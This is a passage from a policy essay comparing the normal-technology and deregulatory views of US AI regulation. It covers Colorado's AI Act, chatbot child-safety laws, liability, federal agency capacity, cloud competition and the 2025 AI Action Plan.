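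Some deregulators also support mandatory disclosure. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute writes in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandated transparency is "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who thinks existing law holds AI companies accountable, proposes a transparency requirement for frontier developers in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. Thierer is open to a federal disclosure rule but wants Congress to override the state versions. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, thinks a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it overrides state laws. SB 53 partly addresses the complaint about conflicting rules, because California can let developers report incidents under a federal standard that is at least as strict.

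Disclosure rules for the largest developers therefore do little to distinguish the two camps. A possible reason is that a company loses little when the law requires what it already does. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the modest state proposals that became law mirrored what the industry was already doing, while stricter ones failed. Even so, Leading the Future spent heavily to defeat Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, so part of the industry evidently thought that such laws would hurt it or lead to others that would.

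### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 AI Act addressed more ordinary harms. It covered "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, that make consequential decisions about people or are a substantial factor in making them. Companies that built or used these systems would have owed a duty of reasonable care. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the act also required annual impact assessments, which are written studies of how a system might affect people.

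The act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis, who had signed it, warned that it would create a "complex compliance regime" and later endorsed a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Legislators delayed the act until June 30, 2026. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced it.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions. The law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, and companies will instead have to disclose their use of these tools, keep records and respect certain consumer rights. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares this approach to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, and notes that companies will have to give consumers satisfactory explanations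 of AI-assisted decisions. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but the state may not be able to enforce it then. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the original act in court. LawFuel reports that the resulting stay on enforcement also covers the replacement, and lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI will file that request only after the state finishes writing its detailed rules.

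Narayanan and Kapoor object to "high-risk" categories for their own reasons. They think labeling a whole domain, such as insurance or hiring, may be a mistake because tasks within a domain can differ in risk more than the domains do. An insurer might use AI to decide whether to pay a claim, which could ruin someone, or to turn scanned forms into text, which is fairly harmless. AI will also create tasks that legislators haven't thought of, and labeling a domain in advance may put those tasks in the wrong category.

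The passage doesn't name Colorado, so applying it to the state's act is an inference, and an imperfect one. The act applied to a tool only if the tool was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, so software that just reads forms probably wouldn't have been covered. A related objection applies better. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against making developers of general-purpose models responsible for risks in settings they can't foresee, and the original act put a broad duty on developers.

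Thierer objects to the same terms, but more because their definitions would vary from state to state than because the categories are badly drawn. He told Congress that companies could face dozens of different definitions of "high risk", "substantial factor" and "consequential decision". He wants Congress to bar the states' audits and impact assessments altogether rather than redraw the categories. If anyone does impose rules of this kind in advance, he thinks it should be the federal government, applying existing civil rights law.

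Narayanan and Kapoor want such rules to be more flexible, which implies redesigning them so that duties depend on the task and the degree of human oversight. For example, an insurer that let AI reject claims would have to do more than one that used it to read forms. Thierer's objection leads instead to repealing such duties.

Colorado formally repealed its act but in effect redesigned it. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes the new statute as the result of years of negotiation between groups that wanted more consumer protection and groups worried about costs. Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that it still applies broadly to consequential decisions. Deregulators got rid of the assessments but did not get a return to general law. Under the new law, a rejected applicant should at least learn that the employer used a hiring tool, which would make the old laws against discrimination easier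 to use.

Disclosure can tell an applicant that a hiring tool gave her a low score, but not whether the tool works. In his Internet Archive talk, Kapoor singled out software that predicts how individuals will behave, including hiring tools, as the area with the most "snake oil". He said developers often have no evidence for their claims, and some of the predictions may be impossible to make. Impact assessments might have exposed some of these products, but losing them may matter less than it seems, because an employer that has already paid for a tool is not the most skeptical judge of it. Requiring independent evidence that a tool works would address Kapoor's complaint more directly than either Colorado law does.

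### Chatbots and minors

Some teenagers have killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Kapoor called this a "product safety issue" and said it is exactly the kind of harm that becomes prominent if AI is a normal technology. On this view, chatbots have to meet safety requirements, as other products do, and their makers have obligations to users. He mentioned OpenAI's parental controls and other restrictions, and thought companies could do much more. He didn't say which obligations a statute should contain.

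A law of this kind would hardly count as "extraordinary" under the test Kapoor and Narayanan later proposed. The harm has already happened, the burden falls on the company that designed the product, and a legislature can act through its normal process. Kapoor and Narayanan could therefore support much stricter rules for chatbots than for model releases, although this is an inference.

Kapoor was speaking with Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas who has written with Thierer in favor of overriding state AI laws. Frazier agreed that AI companions had led to tragic outcomes, but put more weight on older problems. He asked why children are so lonely and why they can't see mental health professionals, and he wanted public help for parents who don't know how to discuss AI with their children. Kapoor agreed that AI was interacting with problems institutions had faced for years,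 and the two differed mostly in emphasis.

The Cato Institute more firmly opposes new rules. It argues that families have different values, that companies have an incentive to build the controls parents ask for, and that a ban on discussing self-harm could stop chatbots from referring users to help. It also objects to age verification, because a company has to check everyone to find out who is under 18, which means collecting identity documents that thieves can steal. Discord, a chat service, lost about 70,000 IDs it had collected to comply with a British law. Cato accepts existing laws aimed at specific harms, such as the one protecting the data of children under 13, and it prefers a federal bill that would fund AI education to bills that would restrict access.

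OpenAI added controls without a statute, so the point about incentives is partly right, but Kapoor describes those changes as a response to the deaths. Customers can't demand protection from a danger they don't know about. Legislators might not have foreseen it either, so a rule requiring companies to monitor and report harm would have been more useful than one that tried to list every danger in advance.

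California chose a rule roughly of that kind. SB 243, in effect since the start of 2026, makes companies that run companion chatbots adopt and publish protocols for preventing suicidal content. The companies must also report to the state on those protocols and on how often they refer users to crisis services. A stricter bill, AB 1064, would have banned companion chatbots for minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harming a child (Rogers, 2026). Governor Newsom vetoed it because he thought it could keep minors from using AI at all. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* shares that concern, although Public Knowledge is a consumer advocacy group, not a deregulatory one. Child-safety advocates, however, thought the industry had weakened SB 243.

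By then positions no longer followed the usual camps. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, opposes bans and universal age checks. But it wants Congress to make operating systems offer a "trustworthy child flag", which parents could turn on for a child's account. Ball goes further in Hyperdimensional's *On AI and Children*. He would require large AI companies to verify or detect users' ages, limit what chatbots show minors, and offer parental controls. Cato would reject at least the first of these requirements. Narayanan and Kapoor may too, since their principle of least privilege counts against collecting more personal data than a task needs, but that too is an inference.

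The case for some new rule is stronger for child safety on chatbots than for hiring, where civil rights law already forbids employers to discriminate, with or without software. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, argues that existing child-safety rules were built for online platforms and don't fit chatbots well. Much of the harm comes from what the chatbot itself writes, rather than from other users' posts.

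### Liability, waivers and sandboxes

Ball makes the best version of the argument from existing law. He argues that the common law applies to AI systems in a way it traditionally hasn't to internet services. A federal law, Section 230, has long shielded websites from lawsuits over what their users post. In *Be It Enacted*, he calls "accountability" a euphemism for liability and says we already have laws for it. He adds that the country may one day have to change those laws profoundly to keep the AI industry healthy.

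An article in Just Security describes how AI companies defend themselves in pending lawsuits over suicide and violence. The plaintiffs rely on the same general laws that deregulators recommend. The developers reply that a chatbot is a service, so product liability law doesn't apply. They also deny negligence, arguing that they owe no duty of care to people who use a chatbot for therapy. If courts accept both arguments, the plaintiffs will have little recourse under general law.

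Defendants always deny liability and judges may disagree with them, as a deregulator can fairly answer. The common law develops this way, but it takes years, and in the meantime nobody knows what the law requires. Narayanan and Kapoor liken the uncertainty about AI liability to the uncertainty that once surrounded small drones. A legislature could simply declare that a chatbot is a product. According to Public Knowledge, New York's bill S 5668 would go further and make companies strictly liable if they failed to follow safety measures and a minor then harmed himself.

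Legislatures also have to decide how to divide liability between the company that builds a system and the one that uses it. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* compares how the state's two laws do this. The original made companies jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect all of her damages from any company at fault. The replacement uses comparative fault, so each company pays only its share. Suppose an employer is 70% responsible for $100,000 of damage, the developer of its hiring tool is 30% responsible, and the employer goes bankrupt. The victim could collect the full $100,000 from the developer under the original law, but only $30,000 under the replacement.

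The new law also makes developers liable only for uses they intended, marketed or agreed to in a contract. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably like that, because it puts responsibility on whoever knows the circumstances of use. Comparative fault is a harder case for them. It is fairer to developers, but victims bear the loss when a deployer can't pay, and Narayanan and Kapoor want to compensate people whom AI harms economically. When an AI company's own agents cause damage during a test, there is usually no separate deployer to share the blame. Narayanan and Kapoor want the company to be liable in such cases, and Ball could accept that without any new statute.

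Other proposals would suspend rules instead of adding them. In a *regulatory sandbox*, a government lets companies test a product under relaxed rules, usually for a limited time and with supervision. Thierer recommends that states use sandboxes and "learning labs" in sectors they already regulate. This suits permissionless innovation because the company can experiment first and the state can write permanent rules later.

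Kapoor has said that even an AI system that answered legal questions perfectly could run into state laws against practicing law without a license. LegalZoom, which sells far simpler help with forms, has faced several lawsuits on those grounds. Kapoor wants states to update these laws so that people can get cheaper legal help. He didn't propose a sandbox, but one might help, and anyone who thinks institutions have to change before AI can be useful has an obvious reason to try one.

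Narayanan and Kapoor's support for a particular sandbox would probably depend on its terms. They think lawmakers should judge any AI policy partly by how much evidence it produces. A legal-services sandbox that required companies to record their errors and made the results public would do well by that standard. A waiver with no reporting duty would remove a rule without producing evidence of whether it was needed. It also matters whether the state suspends only its own rules or also takes away customers' right to sue, because a client who lost her home after bad advice from an AI lawyer would still need compensation.

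The safe harbors in *Common Ground* are waivers too, but they protect outsiders who look for faults in AI systems, while a sandbox protects the companies that sell them. A state could offer both on the condition that companies in the sandbox let independent researchers test their products.

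## State capacity and the distribution of power

Government needs officials who can read the incident reports that California, New York and Illinois will collect and who understand AI well enough to act on them. Deregulators also need competent officials to enforce existing law, but many deregulators want a smaller government. The two camps therefore disagree more clearly about how much state capacity to fund than about disclosure rules.

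### What resilience requires

Suppose a new AI model can find flaws in the software that hospitals use. To protect a rural hospital, government testers have to discover this capability, preferably before criminals do. Another agency has to tell hospitals which systems are at risk and what to install. Congress probably has to provide money, because a small hospital may have no security staff. If any of these institutions fails, or doesn't share what it knows, the hospital stays exposed.

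Kapoor and Narayanan admit in their May 2026 Knight Institute essay that the federal government "isn't exactly well known for being competent" at such work. They blame procedures and veto points (places where someone can block a decision) that have accumulated over decades. The only effort to coordinate cyber defenses that they mention is a letter from members of Congress recommending such coordination.

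A ban is much easier to start. The president would not need a new statute or new money from Congress, because he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets him direct private companies in the name of national defense. The Commerce Department needed only a letter to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kapoor and Narayanan add that such measures are "morally satisfying", because the companies that create the risks bear most of the burden.

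Announcing a ban takes less state capacity than running a resilience program, but enforcing the ban for years would take inspectors and diplomats, as Kapoor and Narayanan's own account of nuclear weapons shows. Officials would also have to be able to evaluate a model to tell whether it is dangerous enough to ban. People who expect superintelligence therefore want state capacity too. In the Asterisk essay, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team agreed that governments should build the expertise to follow AI's progress and evaluate models. They also want governments to help when somebody other than an AI company has to put defenses in place.

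But opponents could use Kapoor and Narayanan's admission against them. A supporter of licensing could conclude that crude controls are better than a hospital program Congress never funds, and a deregulator could conclude that government should attempt less. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that the country has to get better at ordinary policymaking anyway, for the sake of later technologies and democracy. That is a good reason to try, but it helps little if the improvement comes too late.

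### The "procedure fetish"

In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor take part of their diagnosis from Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan. They use his phrase "procedure fetish" for what they consider excessive caution in government agencies' use of AI. In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), Bagley argued that lawyers overrate how well procedural rules keep agencies legitimate and free of capture by interest groups, and that administrative law "could achieve more by doing less".

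In *The Procedure Fetish*, his Notice & Comment summary of the article, Bagley notes that Republicans have proposed bills that would add steps an agency must complete before it can regulate. Republicans expect the steps to prevent regulation, and Democrats oppose the bills for the same reason. Bagley asks why, if adding procedures helps libertarians, Democrats don't try to remove some existing ones. Among other things, he would reconsider how strictly judges enforce notice and comment, the process in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and responds to the public's objections.

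Bagley and Daniel Ho of Stanford later made the same complaint about AI. Notice & Comment's *Artificial Intelligence in Government Services* quotes their op-ed against the Biden administration's proposed rules for AI in these services. The rules would have required agencies to consult outside groups, create a way to appeal the AI's decisions, and let people opt out. Bagley and Ho objected to applying all these requirements to every service. The Postal Service, for example, has used a crude form of AI to read ZIP codes since 1965, and few people would want to appeal how it read an envelope.

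Ho also argued that human decisions are a poor standard to protect, because 44% of denials of SNAP benefits (federal food assistance) are inaccurate. Jennifer Pahlka, an expert on government technology, explains more carefully in testimony published by the Niskanen Center that about one in six decisions on SNAP eligibility is wrong in substance, and that the figure reaches 44% only if procedural errors count. An error rate of one in six still supports Ho's point.

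Narayanan and Kapoor see another problem with waiting. People already ask chatbots about taxes and welfare because the rules are complicated and agencies offer nothing comparable, so private companies end up performing a basic government function with less accountability.

Deregulators would agree with much of this. Bagley himself says red tape can be as bad for government as it is for business. A Cato Institute article expresses hope that AI will reduce the delays that "stifle commerce", and describes an Energy Department program that checks permit applications for missing paperwork.

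The disagreement is about which government actions should become easier. Cato wants businesses to get permits faster. Bagley also wants agencies to write regulations faster, and he hopes they will use that power to protect people from private corporations and distribute wealth more fairly. The Republican bills are a good test of this difference, because a deregulator can consistently want quick permits and slow regulations, but Bagley can't, and neither can Narayanan and Kapoor as far as they follow him. Government competence also costs money. Pahlka says agencies need people who can tell which safeguards matter and who have the authority to act on that judgment.

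Still, Kapoor and Narayanan can't want to abolish procedure in general, because they count bypassing normal process as a mark of an extraordinary intervention. Writing during President Trump's first term, Bagley anticipated the worry about giving such a president more freedom to act, and replied that "President Trump is temporary; administrative law is not". That argument is harder to make after the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when Anthropic had good reason to want a court to review the order quickly. A possible compromise would make it easier for agencies to write general rules while protecting the right to challenge an order aimed at one company.

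The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump created in January 2025 to cut spending and staff, may be an example of speed without competence. In an essay published three months later, Narayanan and Kapoor say only that DOGE's use of AI "includes many dubious applications". They name none, so this is weak evidence about DOGE. But they mention it alongside a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law, when warning that governments lose trust if they adopt AI too quickly. They want agencies to use AI and to employ people who can test it first, whereas DOGE promoted AI while helping to shrink the workforce that would have done the testing.

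### Federal agencies in 2025 and 2026

The government's main office for testing AI models is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the AI Safety Institute under Biden and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under Trump. In February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, which would gut the institute. The office survived, but Kevin Stine, who directs NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, told an advisory board that NIST had lost more than 700 positions since Trump took office, according to CyberScoop. His laboratory had lost about 89 people, leaving 289. Figures from the American Institute of Physics (AIP) suggest that NIST lost about a sixth of its staff, compared with about a tenth for the federal civilian workforce as a whole.

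Congress kept NIST's funding fairly steady for 2026, but the administration asked for a large cut for 2027. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the official figures. The table leaves out earmarks, the money Congress directs to particular outside projects, because they add $663 million to the 2026 budget that NIST could not spend on its own work.

| Millions of dollars | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House markup |
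|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST total, without earmarks | 1,157.0 | 1,183.9 | 854.0 | 1,025.2 |
| Laboratory programs | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | 175.0 | 175.0 | 0 | 175.0 |

CAISI was an exception. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* proposes raising CAISI's budget from $11 million to $27 million and adding 34 positions, including specialists in offensive cybersecurity. Most of the scientists would earn between $143,913 and $169,279 a year, far less than leading AI companies pay. With the extra money, the center would aim to publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027 instead of four.

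Narayanan and Kapoor should welcome that increase, but probably not the rest of the request, which would cut $4.5 million from NIST's work on cybersecurity and privacy. It would also end the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which helps small manufacturers adopt new technology. If AI's benefits depend on diffusion, the harm from losing that program could outweigh the benefit of a bigger testing center. Someone who thinks frontier models matter most would choose the testing center over the program, as the administration did.

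Some members of Congress wanted to spend far more on testing. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed amendments to raise it to $100 million and remove a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. He withdrew both, saying nobody yet knew the right numbers, and the committee approved the bill unanimously.

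By November 2026 the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its budget was still $10 million a year. That was about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A new director lasted only days in April, and his replacement left after a few months. The center had also stopped publishing its research, so it seems unlikely to meet the target of eight public evaluations.

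Two former officials said that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. Critics fear that political pressure will alter or suppress the center's findings, while others hope that proximity to the president will bring it attention and money, and they could both be right. For anyone who favors polycentricity, the move concentrates authority in the wrong place, because the same White House can restrict a model and control the experts who might disagree.

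The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a larger role in resilience, because it helps utilities, hospitals and local governments protect their computers. More than a third of its workforce had left by June 2025, according to Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025). It had also paused much of its work with industry after the homeland security secretary ended an important partnership council. Defense One (2025) reported that the administration's 2026 budget proposal would abolish CISA's election security program. MeriTalk reported that the administration asked for a further cut of $707 million for 2027, although the agency already had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025. The White House budget office said CISA had been "more focused on censorship than on protecting the Nation's critical systems". Someone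 who accepted that complaint about CISA's activities could still want a well-staffed cybersecurity agency, and the cut would leave it with fewer people to warn rural hospitals of threats.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of the academic research on AI's risks that Narayanan and Kapoor would like to see. Its decline began before Trump's second term. Asad Ramzanali, a policy researcher at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, accepts the normal-technology view. In his talk *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (2025), he noted that federal research funding outside defense fell by 10% in 2024, in the same week that China announced a 10% increase. The Trump administration has since asked for a 54% cut to NSF in 2027, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026).

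Congress can depart from the president's budget request, and ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* reports that it largely preserved research funding for 2026. But that funding supports research only if agencies spend it. APS News found that NSF was making even fewer awards in 2026 than in 2025, when it and the National Institutes of Health canceled thousands of grants. NSF also reduced its staff in several waves in 2025, but was trying to hire again by February 2026, according to Eos (2026).

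The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the general law against unfair and deceptive business practices, may be the most important agency for deregulators. The argument that existing law is enough depends on the FTC having investigators who understand AI and being able to act against companies the president likes. Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, which put its independence in doubt.

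People who usually disagree about AI policy support testing frontier models. OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase CAISI's funding, and Thierer is open to an increase. Few people in the AI debate as readily defend CISA's advisers or the program that helps small manufacturers. A much smaller state could still include a small, expert testing center, but resilience also requires the less prominent agencies that would act on the center's findings.

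### Open-weight models and "Little Tech"

Narayanan and Kapoor favor competition and open-weight models mainly because they think spreading access limits how far any company or government can use AI to dominate others. Open-weight models also let outside researchers study AI's dangers, and a market with many models has fewer single points of failure. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the use of a proprietary model is easier to monitor, since every request passes through the company that runs it.

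Andreessen and Horowitz want many of the same things for the sake of startups, which they call "Little Tech". In their July 2024 essay *The Little Tech Agenda*, they called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups and argued that big companies use regulation to protect themselves. A company with ten employees can't afford a hundred compliance lawyers, as Google can. Open-weight models let such a company build a product without paying a larger rival for access. Andreessen and Horowitz think helping startups also helps the country, because startups drive American growth and technological leadership.

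Their argument about compliance costs is sound, and Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar one against licensing. But a venture capital firm like theirs makes money when its startups grow very large or when a bigger company buys them, and in the same essay they complained that regulators were preventing such acquisitions. Someone who wants power to stay distributed should be much more worried about them. If Google bought every promising rival, the founders and their investors would do well, but the market would have fewer independent companies.

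Public computing should cause less disagreement, since it widens access without restricting anyone. The House committee that approved Obernolte's bill also voted 29–0 to make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives researchers and students computing power and data. Obernolte worried that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors by large companies". *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NSF announced a new center in September 2026 to expand such access, despite the agency's other troubles.

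A startup can download an open-weight model for free, but it usually has to rent computers from a cloud company to run it. A few very large companies dominate that business.

### Rules for cloud computing

Ramzanali divides the AI industry into layers: from bottom to top, chips, cloud computing, models, and applications. He thinks policymakers pay too much attention to chips and harmful content and too little to the cloud, where Amazon, Microsoft, and Google have about two-thirds of the market. These companies also design chips, build models, sell applications, and invest in other AI companies. Some of their deals include exclusivity or a share of revenue. Ramzanali says cloud companies have already favored businesses they invested in over startups when allocating computing power.

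He suggests three remedies, all of which governments have used in other industries:

- *Interoperability* would require cloud companies to make their services work together, so that a customer could move its data and software to a competitor without rebuilding everything.
- *Nondiscrimination* would require a cloud company to offer similar customers similar terms. Microsoft, for example, could not put a startup at the back of the queue for chips because it competed with a company Microsoft had invested in.
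- *Structural separation* would forbid the same company to own a cloud business and, say, a business that develops AI models. Ramzanali would keep this for cases where it proves necessary.

His precedent is the railroads. At the start of the 20th century, he says, railroad companies controlled 90% of the coal market, and both rival mining companies and industrial customers depended on them to carry coal. States, and later Congress, responded with rules against discriminatory pricing. In 1906 Congress went further and forbade railroads to carry most goods they had produced themselves, a form of structural separation.

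The comparison with railroads has limits. Building a second railroad beside the first is usually wasteful, whereas three cloud companies already compete with one another, and a customer can at least threaten to leave. Ramzanali's market-share figure also covers cloud computing in general, and the market for AI computing could be more or less concentrated. The conflict of interest is still similar, because a company that sells something essential to its own rivals has a reason to treat them badly.

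These proposals divide people who had agreed about open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor's essays do not endorse Ramzanali's list, but the list fits their program well. Their idea of mandatory negotiations between AI companies and publishers would likewise use regulation to correct unequal bargaining power.

A nondiscrimination rule is awkward for Andreessen and Horowitz. They invest in startups, which the rule would protect, so they have a financial reason to support it. But it would also control whom private companies sell to and on what terms, which the principle of permissionless innovation rules out without strong evidence of harm. People who care mostly about speed also have a reason to oppose strict separation. Microsoft financed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google financed Anthropic, partly by supplying the computing power these laboratories needed. If strict separation had prevented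 those deals, frontier models would probably have arrived later.

Deregulators have a good reply to Ramzanali from the same history. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to make railroads charge fair prices, and in 1935 gave it authority over trucking. New trucking companies then needed a certificate to operate, and existing carriers could oppose their applications. A commission created to restrain a powerful industry thus came to protect established companies from competition, until Congress loosened the rules in 1980. Deregulators expect cloud rules to have the same effect. They expect Amazon's engineers to help write an interoperability standard that suits Amazon's systems, and smaller providers to have to pay to comply with it.

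Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that regulation can freeze business models too early partly supports this reply. But in trucking, the harm came mostly from requiring permission to enter the market, and none of Ramzanali's remedies requires such permission. Congress could also exempt small cloud providers, so that compliance costs fell only on the companies whose power the rules were meant to limit. Ensuring that a later Congress didn't add entry restrictions after years of lobbying would be harder.

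The three remedies would also require different amounts of state capacity. To enforce nondiscrimination, officials would have to read confidential contracts and work out whether a startup waited for chips because of a real shortage or because the startup threatened a favored company. NIST could help develop interoperability standards, though its shrinking staff would make this difficult. Structural separation would need less supervision once complete, but the government would first have to win a long fight against some of the richest companies in the world.

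## The 2025 AI Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, the Trump White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a 28-page strategy that asked federal agencies to carry out about a hundred recommendations. The plan has three pillars. The first covers innovation and adoption, the second covers data centers, chip factories and electricity, and the third covers exports, export controls and national security. Some of the recommendations resemble Narayanan and Kapoor's, some come directly from the deregulatory position, and a few are hard to reconcile with either.

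### Where the plan came from

The plan replaced an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Inside Trump’s Ambitious AI Action Plan*, Biden's order stressed coordination across government, safeguards against harm, and building the government's own abilities. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records.

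Three days after revoking Biden's executive order on AI, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It also told them to identify agency actions under Biden's order that hindered that goal, so that the agencies could suspend, revise or rescind them.

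Trump had therefore chosen the plan's purpose, AI dominance, before anyone drafted it, and race accelerationists have the same goal. The order presents dominance as a way to promote human flourishing, competitiveness and security. Narayanan and Kapoor could share those aims, but they wouldn't see dominance as the main way to reach them.

Three officials signed the plan: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, the AI and crypto czar; and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser. The main drafter was Dean Ball, who worked under Kratsios at the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and left the government soon after the plan came out.

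### Ball's account of the drafting

In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview from shortly after his departure, Ball says he "held the pen" for most of the process. This mattered because the drafter decides what to do when two agencies want incompatible changes. The White House had received more than 10,000 public comments, some of which Ball found extremely useful. By late April he had a text about 75% similar to the final one, and he spent the next two and a half months getting agencies to agree to it.

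Ball sent each agency only the groups of recommendations that concerned it, because he expected delays and leaks if the whole government commented on the whole document. He compares the result to 20 or perhaps 40 separate negotiations running at once. He also used AI to predict the agencies' objections. Agencies saw the complete plan only at the last minute, and even then Ball asked them to approve only their own parts.

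This helps explain why the plan is so mixed. An agency could approve the screening of DNA orders without taking a view on state AI laws. Ball describes the plan as many "intellectual entrepreneurial ventures undertaken at the same time", and he advises people who want to influence policy to look for proposals that unlikely allies can support. His own views are mixed too, since he trusts existing law but has proposed disclosure rules and age checks.

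Ball also explains the plan's main weakness. OSTP controls no budget and can't give agencies orders, so he limited the recommendations to what agencies could do with their existing money and legal powers. The plan contained "no 'shalls'", in his words, and depended on agencies wanting to follow it.

### Recommendations that suit the normal-technology program

Narayanan and Kapoor should like much of the first pillar, judging by the program they published in April 2025. The passage on adoption is especially close to their view. According to the White House, the bottleneck is "the limited and slow adoption of AI", especially in large organizations, and not necessarily the supply of models and applications. It blames distrust, complicated regulation, and the lack of clear standards for governance and for reducing risk. If missing standards slow adoption, writing some should speed it up, which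 is Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about small drones.

The proposed remedies include sandboxes, supported by regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration, where companies and researchers could quickly test AI tools if they openly shared their data and results. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably care most about the sharing requirement. NIST would also help develop standards for fields such as health care and measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks.

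Narayanan and Kapoor would probably be warier of how quickly the plan would have government itself adopt AI. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the full list of recommendations, which includes giving frontier language models to every federal employee whose work could benefit. The Defense Department would also switch permanently to AI, "as quickly as practicable", for each workflow it had successfully automated. The employees would at least get training, but Narayanan and Kapoor have warned that agencies lose public trust when they adopt AI too quickly.

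The plan's recommendations on testing address Narayanan's complaint that models can do well in tests but be unreliable in use. The government would invest in testbeds where researchers try AI systems in secure, real-world settings such as farms and hospitals. CAISI, NIST's testing office, would work with developers to test whether frontier models could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Regulators would explore using test results when they apply existing law to AI, which deregulators would probably also welcome.

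The plan also supports open-weight models, partly because they free startups from depending on a closed model's owner and let academics run rigorous experiments. It lets developers decide whether to publish their models, so it rejects restrictions on open release as a form of nonproliferation. The White House also argues that open models could become global standards and should therefore be American, a reason Narayanan and Kapoor don't share.

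The plan identifies a problem in cloud computing that also concerns Asad Ramzanali. A company that needs a lot of computing power must often sign a long contract with one of the largest cloud providers, and most academics and many startups can't afford such contracts. Ramzanali would regulate the providers, while the plan recommends a financial market where a startup could buy computing power for immediate use or agree on a price for later delivery, as commodity buyers do. That might help a startup that needs chips for only a week, but it would do much less to stop a cloud company from favoring businesses it had invested in.

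For workers, the plan recommends AI training, research on how AI affects jobs, and rapid retraining for people who lose theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor want all of these, plus stronger safety nets and compensation. The plan offers little to someone who retrains and still can't find work.

The plan's measures against attacks are close to what Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience. The Department of Homeland Security would set up a center to share warnings about AI-related threats among operators of critical infrastructure, many of whom have little money, according to the plan. Agencies would tell private companies about known flaws in AI systems and add AI to their instructions for handling cyber incidents. These measures could help a rural hospital, for example, but the administration was shrinking the cybersecurity agency that would do some of the work.

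The plan's strictest recommendation would require every institution that receives federal research funding to use synthetic DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify their customers. The government would enforce this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Kapoor and Narayanan asked for better screening the following May. The rule is a good example of regulating something other than AI itself, because it would limit what a laboratory can buy without restricting which AI models anyone can build.

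Still, the plan omits the parts of the program that would affect AI companies most. None of its recommendations would require developers to publish their safety measures, submit to audits, or refrain from suing outside researchers. None would break up or restrain large companies, or tax them to support journalism.

### The deregulatory recommendations

The first pillar begins with a section titled "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". OSTP would ask businesses and the public which federal rules hold AI back, and the White House budget office would work with agencies to revise or repeal them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* welcomed this on the grounds that most barriers to adoption are old rules written without AI in mind, particularly in health care, finance and education. Kapoor has made a similar point about laws on who may give legal advice.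 A supporter of the normal-technology program could therefore back the review, but would want agencies to update many of the rules rather than just delete them.

The recommendation about the FTC is harder to defend. The plan calls for a review of all FTC investigations begun under Biden, to make sure they do not advance "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". It also calls for a review of final orders and settlements, and for the FTC to seek to change or cancel any that impose such a burden.

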